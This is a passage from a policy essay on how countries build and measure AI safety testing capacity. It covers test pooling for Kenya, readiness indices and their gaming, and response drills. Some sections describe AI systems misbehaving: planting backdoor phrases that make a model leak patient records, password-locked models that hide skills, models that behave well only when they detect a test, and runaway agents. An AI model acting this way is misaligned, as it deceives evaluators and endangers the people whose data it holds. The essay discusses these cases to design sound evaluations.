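Demand could quickly exceed what the institute can supply. If 20 countries each asked for two engineers for three months, the requests would take ten person-years, or about a tenth of a year's work by the institute's technical staff. Training visiting testers would let the same staff help more countries, because the visitors could go home and train others.

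Britain can give other countries better warnings about AI models, but not a way to make the models reliably act as their developers intend. The institute's directors also wrote in their November letter that nobody yet knows how to do this (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

The compact faces a political obstacle. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Both are in the G20 and endorsed the vaguer New Delhi Declaration, but independent checks on developers would require much more of them. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) had suggested the less ambitious course of Britain helping medium-sized powers to cooperate. These countries could pool their testers without waiting for the United States or China, though they would still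 need access to American and Chinese companies' models. Kenya is neither a great power nor a member of the G20, where the African Union would have to speak for it.

Britain intends to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That may make other governments more willing to negotiate, but it leaves access voluntary for now, both for the institute and for anyone who relies on it.

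Companies have since made their own pledges. On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that firms including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed ten principles on developing AI responsibly. The Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where King Charles had hosted a meeting on the subject, cover the companies' own conduct and do not provide any government with testers.

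### How much to pool

The case for pooling tests is strongest for dangers that are the same everywhere. A model that can help someone make a pathogen in London can do so in Nairobi, so a second institute that repeats the test learns little specific to Kenya. Good testers are scarce and expensive. If all ten members spent two weeks testing the full capabilities of the same model, they would use 20 team-weeks. Two teams could do the work in four team-weeks, leaving the other eight teams free to study something else.

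However, a second team can catch errors that the first misses. Singapore's engineers might never have found the fault in their mathematics score if the Americans and British had not run the same test. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture", in which every institute relies on the same untested assumptions. Some duplication is therefore useful as a check, and a good pool would have two or three members test each important model separately before comparing results.

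Pooling works less well for dangers that depend on local conditions. Foreign testers could easily overlook a fraud that relies on how Kenyans pay each other, and they may not know which old machines keep a county hospital running. They could ask, but for another state to build a realistic copy of its hospital network, Kenya would have to hand over details of the network's weaknesses. A close ally might keep those details safe, or its intelligence service might use them.

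A country that relies on another's capability also depends on that country's access. Britain has some of the best testers in the world, yet the US government interrupted its early access for 17 days in the autumn. A country that relied on British findings would have been cut off too, by a decision it had no say in and that nobody had to tell it about. Relying on several countries reduces this risk, but not by much if they all depend on the same few American companies.

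For these reasons, Kenya should rely on others for most of its knowledge of frontier models' general abilities and keep a small evaluation capability of its own. It would need a few people who can read a foreign test report closely enough to catch a swapped label. They would also keep a private set of fraud and phishing tasks in Kiswahili and run it on open-weight models whenever they liked. Someone would need the authority to warn banks and hospitals.

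The computing for this need not cost much. Adan and colleagues studied a set of African projects, including one by the Ugandan group Sunbird AI, which completed a study of speech recognition with about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips. In another, a South African team assessed how well models detect sentiment in local languages, using its university's own machines, some rented computing and volunteers, with no outside funding. Adan and colleagues rated only these two projects highly independent, and only in these did African researchers control both the design and the resources. Neither project involved dangerous abilities, and tests of agents need far more computing, but a test involving fraud in Kiswahili is more like these projects than like a test involving a 32-step attack on a company network.

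So small a team is fragile. If two of its four engineers left for a bank, Kenya would have half a team and might be better off with a reliable foreign partner. Belmar faces the same danger. A regional team would be more resilient. Tanzanians and Ugandans speak Kiswahili too, and many of the same frauds would work on them. The three governments could share the engineers and the test questions, while each kept its own list of vulnerable hospitals at home. Kenya would then provide capability to other countries as well as rely on theirs.

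## How national capability is measured, and what the measures miss

Suppose Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda set up a regional testing team. After two years, their finance ministries will want to know whether the team was worth the money. Its director could point to evidence at four levels.

| Level | What it covers | Example | What can go wrong next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money, staff, computers | Eight engineers and a yearly budget | No developer lets them examine a model |
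| Activities | Work done | 200 tests | The tests are too easy to reveal anything |
| Outputs | Reports and warnings | A report on phishing in Kiswahili | The banks never read it |
| Outcomes | Risks found and reduced | Banks block a fraud that the team discovered | Nobody notices the thefts that did not happen |

The ministries care most about outcomes, but inputs such as budgets are much easier to count. A large budget is good evidence of safety only if nothing goes wrong between the spending and the outcomes.

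Capability is what a country is able to do, so none of the four levels measures it directly. A year with no fires, or only small ones that go out by themselves, does not show whether a fire brigade is good. Outcomes partly reflect luck, so a fair assessment would use evidence from several levels. Most published measures cover only inputs and outputs, or count laws and plans that exist on paper.

### The World Internet Conference assessment

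The published assessment that comes closest to measuring safety capability is in the November 2026 report from the World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing. Eleven people at Beijing institutions wrote the report, including Zeng Yi, one of the programme's two leaders. Contributors include Chinese AI developers such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, and foreign groups such as the British Standards Institution. China is one of the countries assessed, so the writers were partly judging their own government.

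The assessment covered 24 countries and used 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. The questions are grouped into 22 indicators across six dimensions. Each country received a tier for each indicator: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. In the assessment, S and A are signs of "relatively stable arrangements".

The researchers used only public information. Laws and institutions had to exist on 31 August 2026, while enforcement, exercises and other actions counted if they took place between January 2024 and that date. General cybersecurity and data protection laws did not count, and evidence that a country had adopted a rule was not enough to show that it had carried it out. The researchers recorded the document behind each judgement, so anyone with those records could check their work.

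| Dimension | Ratings in the top two tiers | Most widespread strength | Rarest strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards, 16 of 24 countries | Resources and ability to implement, 7 |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Identifying and tracking risks, 16 | Registering and auditing AI systems, 6 |
| Cooperation and capacity-building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies, 14 | Cross-border warnings and exercises, 7 |
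| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports, 10 | Incident reporting, 6 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research, 11 | Reducing risks and controlling deployment, 5 |
| Accountability | 27% | Rules for AI agents, about a third of countries | Data, supply chains and open models, 5 |

The 24 countries were rated on 22 indicators, and the percentages imply that about 205 of the 528 ratings, or 39%, are in the top two tiers. Countries do best at work a ministry can do with lawyers and diplomats, such as writing standards and joining international bodies, and worse at work that needs engineers. Only 11 of the 24 reach the top two tiers for safety research, and fewer than 40% do so for red teaming and related tests. Only six do so for incident reporting, which would have helped Australia most after the Medicare breach.

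The 13 high-income countries in the sample have much higher overall readiness than the other two groups, which are about equal. The eight upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil, have made progress on institutions and on monitoring and response, but are weaker on accountability and cooperation. The third group combines lower-middle-income and low-income countries, and consists of Egypt, Ethiopia and India. It is especially weak in technical safety and evaluation, and in accountability.

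Three countries are too few to support much of a conclusion about poor countries. Technical safety has four indicators, so the group has only 12 ratings for it, and one better rating for Ethiopia would raise the group's share by eight percentage points. Kenya is the only one of the Network's nine countries missing from the sample. Countries were chosen partly for the availability of public information, which probably excluded some of those about which least is known.

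### How two people can earn the top tier

The indicator for safety research, 2.1, shows what a tier means. The researchers start at the top of this list and give a country the first tier whose conditions it meets:

- S: the country has a national body or programme for AI safety research, dedicated public funding, an official method or framework for assessing risk, and at least one official safety or risk report since 2024.
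- A: it has the body and the report, plus either the funding or the framework.
- B: it has the body, the framework or the report.
- C: its institutions have published safety research or joined in international research.
- D: it meets none of these conditions.

Suppose Corvia, the country with a strict law and no engineers, wants a better rating. It hires two people to form a National AI Safety Institute and gives a local professor a small grant. One hire writes a ten-page risk framework, and the other writes a report summarising foreign institutes' findings. Corvia now meets all four conditions and gets an S. The British institute, with more than 100 technical staff, cannot score higher because S is the top tier.

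Belmar's forty engineers spend the year testing open-weight models. They use a foreign risk framework and keep their reports secret to avoid helping criminals. Belmar gets a B because it has a national body and dedicated funding but no official framework or public report. Corvia, which cannot test anything, ranks two tiers higher.

The rule is deliberately based on whether a country has key arrangements, not on a points total, so nobody has to decide how many reports are worth one laboratory. It works well for finding countries that lack the basics but badly for comparing countries that have them. Requiring a minimum number of full-time testers would help if governments published such figures.

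Indicator 2.3 covers red teaming and other safety tests, and a country can do well on it without any public-sector testers. A country reaches tier A if domestic institutions have published red-team results for particular models, along with tests of whole systems or agents. The sources for the ratings include the documents that companies publish with their models. Arden, whose government employs nobody who can test a model, would get an A for the work of its two AI companies. If it also required companies to assess their models before deployment, it would get an S. This makes sense in an assessment of whole countries, including their businesses, but a high rating on 2.3 does not show that a government can check what a company tells it.

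EU law also complicates the comparison, because regulations that apply directly in member states count toward the ratings of France, Germany and Italy. Companies there must obey the AI Act, but the European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. One law can therefore improve three countries' ratings even if none of the three governments has anyone who can test such a model.

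A "no" is weaker evidence than a "yes", because it means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. They warn that the arrangement may still exist. Some governments publish less than others, and some official websites are hard to reach, so part of the gap between rich and poor countries may reflect differences in how much they publish.

The report gives no country an overall score or rank. It states that the sample should not be read as a judgement of any country's capacity and that the findings do not extend to countries outside it. These limits are sensible, but readers may ignore them. The report includes a chart of the 24 countries' ratings, so a journalist could easily add them up and rank the countries.

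### Other measures, and whether they agree

Zeng and some of the same colleagues had published a ranking 21 months earlier. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) gave 40 countries scores out of 100 based on six pillars. It counted safety institutes, laws, research papers, patents, reported incidents and participation in ten international activities, including the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The United States came first with 76.0 and Peru last with 15.8.

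They gave credit generously. Most of the laws they counted dealt mainly with cybersecurity or information security, which the newer assessment excludes. They credited Argentina for an "Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security", but the source they cited is a government notice about new tools against cybercrime, so the unit probably uses AI to catch criminals rather than testing AI. They also credited China for a network of safety organisations. Araujo and colleagues, who looked at what seems to be the same network in September 2024, found relatively little government involvement and could not tell whether the network had contributed to the projects on its website.

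Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) compiled the Government AI Readiness Index 2025 for Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. It uses 69 indicators, on subjects such as computing, skills, public services and resilience, to measure how far the governments of 195 countries can use AI to benefit the public. Earlier editions focused more narrowly on using AI in public services, so China's rise from 23rd to 8th place in a year may be partly due to the change of method. The compilers think China probably deserves a still higher place, because much of what it does is hard to see from outside. They replaced the first version, published in December 2025, because it contained incorrect scores and rankings.

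UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) produces a separate report on each participating country. UNESCO does not want to rank countries. An independent consultant or research organisation does the work with a national team that includes officials, academics, companies and civil society. The questions cover law, society, research, the economy and infrastructure. For many laws and policies, the team must find out whether anyone has assessed their efficacy, which is closer to measuring outcomes than checking that they exist. The national team can learn things that an outside researcher would not find online, but a government that helps write its own assessment may soften it. India's technology ministry and UNESCO launched the Indian report together at the New Delhi summit, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*.

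| Measure | Countries | What the researchers count | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference | 24 | Laws, bodies, published tests, records of official action | No |
| *Global Index for AI Safety* | 40 | Institutes, laws, papers, patents, incidents, international activities | Yes |
| Iida and colleagues | 195 | Policies, computing, skills, public services, resilience | Yes |
| UNESCO | Those that take part | Answers about law, society, research, the economy and infrastructure | No |

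Only two of the four, the safety index and the Oxford Insights index, rank countries. All 40 countries in the safety index also appear in the Oxford Insights index, and the top 12 in the safety index are all among the top 15 in the Oxford Insights index.

A rank correlation measures how closely the full lists agree. It is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation is a moderate 0.6 across all 40 countries, but almost exactly zero among the 28 countries below the safety index's top 12, so the position of one of these 28 in one ranking does little to predict its position in the other.

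Argentina is 13th in the safety index and 56th in the Oxford Insights index. Denmark is 37th of 40 in the safety index but 11th in the world in the Oxford Insights index, where it has the highest score of any country for resilience, which includes preparing for new risks to safety and security. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since the compilers asked different questions. But the safety index also separates the 28 countries ranked 13th to 40th by very little. Their scores run from 27.9 down to 15.8, a range about as wide as the gap between the 12th country and the 13th. Crediting or discounting a single institution could move a country many places.

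A fifth measure comes closer to checking whether governments do what they have promised. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, assessed 135 countries on subjects such as workers' rights, safety and governments' own use of AI. They found that 126 governments had made some kind of commitment. Where a framework was active, they found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases, and in 45% in the Global South. If the frameworks counted by other measures show the same gap, those measures give countries credit for many frameworks that have not visibly been put into practice. The methodology paper, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), says that the index does not directly assess whether government measures achieve their aims, and that some scores and ranks would change under other reasonable methods.

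Some researchers have given up on ranking countries. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 country assessments and treats readiness as a way to diagnose what is holding a country back. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) tie every score to a particular provision in an official document, so that readers can look it up. Such a score is more useful to an official than a position in a league table, because it shows which provision to fix. The framework covers seven countries and the EU, and the researchers state explicitly that it assesses policies on paper, not their results.

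### Why capability is hard to see from outside

Some of the best work is secret, including much of the British institute's research, so researchers who rely on public records give no credit for it. They could ask governments to describe it in confidence, but readers would then have to trust the researchers.

Capability can also change before an assessment of it is published. The World Internet Conference's assessment used evidence collected up to 31 August 2026. Britain lost early access to some American models in September and had apparently regained it by the time the assessment appeared in November. The assessment would probably have missed the loss even with a later cutoff, because none of its 130 facts is directly about whether government testers can examine an unreleased model. The closest concerns only whether "arrangements exist" for assessment before deployment.

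Yes-or-no facts also stay true after the situation behind them has changed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in the British institute's mandate within 15 months, but an official checking whether Britain had an institute would have written "yes" throughout. The American center had stopped publishing its research by autumn 2026, yet a single report from 2024 would still satisfy the condition in indicator 2.1. Such facts are poor evidence of whether a capability will last. An assessor could allow for this by counting only work from the past 12 months, though small institutes that publish rarely would then move up and down from year to year.

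Safety tests are becoming harder to interpret. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026) summarises evidence that models are learning to distinguish them from real use. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, an institute could run more tests, publish more reports and improve its rating while learning less about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Once governments care about a rating, they have a reason to pursue the rating itself. Corvia's two-person institute is invented, but governments and newspapers do treat high rankings as achievements. Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety* presented the kingdom's place in the Global Index for AI Safety as a sign of major progress. It also reported that Saudi Arabia contributes 8.3% of the world's research on AI safety, but in the index that figure is the share of Saudi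 Arabia's own AI papers that concern safety. The country published 217 of the roughly 33,000 safety papers from the 40 countries in the index, or about 0.7%.

In his foreword to the report by Adams and colleagues, Vilas Dhar, who runs a foundation that funds work on AI, warns that when nearly every government can point to a commitment, the pressure to turn it into protection may fade. A government that only wants a better score would choose the cheapest missing item, and a framework costs far less than a team of testers. Ratings can still do some good, because an official in a neglected ministry can use a bad one to ask for money.

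Measuring outcomes directly would avoid much of this, but successful safety work often leaves nothing to observe. If Belmar's engineers persuade a developer to repair a flaw before release, a hospital attack that might have exploited it never happens, so there is nothing for newspapers to report. The British institute found dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but outsiders cannot tell how many of them the companies would have found themselves, or how many would have been exploited by criminals.

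Incidents are easier to count, but the counts are misleading. The OECD's monitor, which relies largely on news reports, recorded 366 AI incidents in 2022 and 7,979 in 2024, according to the *Global Index for AI Safety*. Many more people used AI over those two years and journalists wrote about it more, so the rise does not mean that governments became 20 times worse at preventing harm. Incidents also lower a country's score in the index, so a government that began to detect and publish them could see its rating fall. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that no standardised data exist for tracking progress on fairness, privacy or explainability.

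### Giving every institute the same flawed model

Medical laboratories regularly take tests in which they analyse samples whose contents the organisers already know. AI institutes could take similar tests. An organiser might take ten copies of an open-weight model and plant a hidden flaw in five of them, such as a phrase that makes the model hand over patients' records. Each institute would have two weeks to work out which copies were flawed.

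The organiser would have to count false alarms as well as flaws found, because a team could find all five flaws by marking all ten copies as flawed. Belmar's engineers might pick five copies, four of them flawed, but a team picking five at random would do at least as well about one time in ten. With 20 copies, half of them flawed, a team picking ten at random would find at least eight of the ten flaws only about once in 87 attempts. One contest with a few models would therefore prove little, and a ranking based on it would be as fragile as the lower half of the safety index.

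A variation would test elicitation, which is often the weakest point of an evaluation. The organiser could train a model to hide a skill until it received a password, then give the testers the model without the password. The organiser would know how well the model performed with the password, and could compare that with the testers' result to measure how much they had missed. Ordinary tests don't allow this comparison, because nobody knows a new model's full ability.

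The members of the Network have already run the same models in joint exercises, so they could probably manage the logistics. Persuading institutes to take part would be harder, because an institute that scored poorly could lose its budget. The organiser could give each institute its own score privately and publish only the spread of scores. That would help directors improve their institutes, but it would not help a finance ministry choose which institute to trust.

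A planted flaw is also easier to define than a natural one. An institute could become very good at finding hidden phrases and still miss a model that pursues a task recklessly. The organiser would need to vary the flaws and keep the next set secret. The contest would also measure only the ability to find flaws, so Arden could win by hiring a good team and then do nothing with the results.

### Timing the response

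An assessor could measure whether a government can act by timing its response. The World Internet Conference assessment instead gives credit for holding an exercise, regardless of how well it went. Elsewhere, the same report suggests cross-border contact points, response deadlines and retests after repairs. It cites Polaris II, a World Health Organization exercise from April 2026 that tested how countries would share information and mobilise staff in a disease outbreak.

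Real incidents already give some rough response times. In July 2026, the British institute's staff contained their runaway agents within about an hour of discovering them. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach about three months after it happened. These times aren't directly comparable, because the first is counted from discovery and the second from the break-in. A useful measure would separately record the time from event to discovery, from discovery to warning, and from warning to repair.

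In a hypothetical unannounced drill in Belmar, the organisers tell the testing team that an AI agent is breaking into a particular kind of hospital server. The team confirms the weakness in four hours. The health ministry takes three days to approve a warning, and five weeks pass before nine in ten hospitals have installed the repair. Hiring more engineers might save an hour or two. Letting the team issue warnings itself would save three days, and helping hospitals with repairs could save weeks. No index would have shown the minister which of these changes would save the most time.

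Speed alone would be a bad target, because a team can respond quickly by warning about everything. The organisers should include false reports and count how often the team passes them on. They should also keep the date secret from the ministry, or officials will draft the warning in advance. Even then, a drill is easier than a real attack, in which nobody knows at first what has happened.

Such drills would suit countries that borrow most of their capability. Kenya could ask the British institute to send a practice warning and measure how long it took to reach the banks in Nairobi. The drill would require no computing power and no access to a model. If the warning sat unread in an inbox for a week, Kenya could fix that for less than the cost of employing one engineer.

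### Checking whether findings changed a release

The most direct evidence of an outcome would be a developer changing or delaying a model because of what government testers found. An auditor could collect every flaw an institute reported to developers in a year and find out what the developers did about each one. A national audit office with security clearance could read the confidential files and publish only the totals. The World Internet Conference assessment provides a precedent, since it gives a country credit if auditors examine the government's own use of AI and officials then act on their recommendations.

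Suppose Belmar's engineers get early access to a model and report 20 flaws. The developer already knew about eight of them, according to its internal records. It repairs nine of the other 12 before release, and the engineers test the new version to confirm the repairs. Belmar can then claim credit for at most nine of its 20 reports, and perhaps fewer, since the developer might have found some of those flaws itself in the following weeks.

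The auditor would also have to judge how serious each flaw was, because testers could otherwise improve their results by reporting trivial ones. Developers might refuse to share their records, and where access is voluntary, a demanding audit could make them less willing to give testers access to models. An institute could begin with its own records, by publishing how many serious flaws it had reported and how many were gone when it tested the released model.

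The auditor should also list the important models the institute never tested. In September 2026, for example, the British institute could not report any flaws in Mythos 5.1 because it did not have the model. If the auditor counted only tested models, an institute that lost access to the most dangerous ones could still report that developers had repaired every flaw it found.
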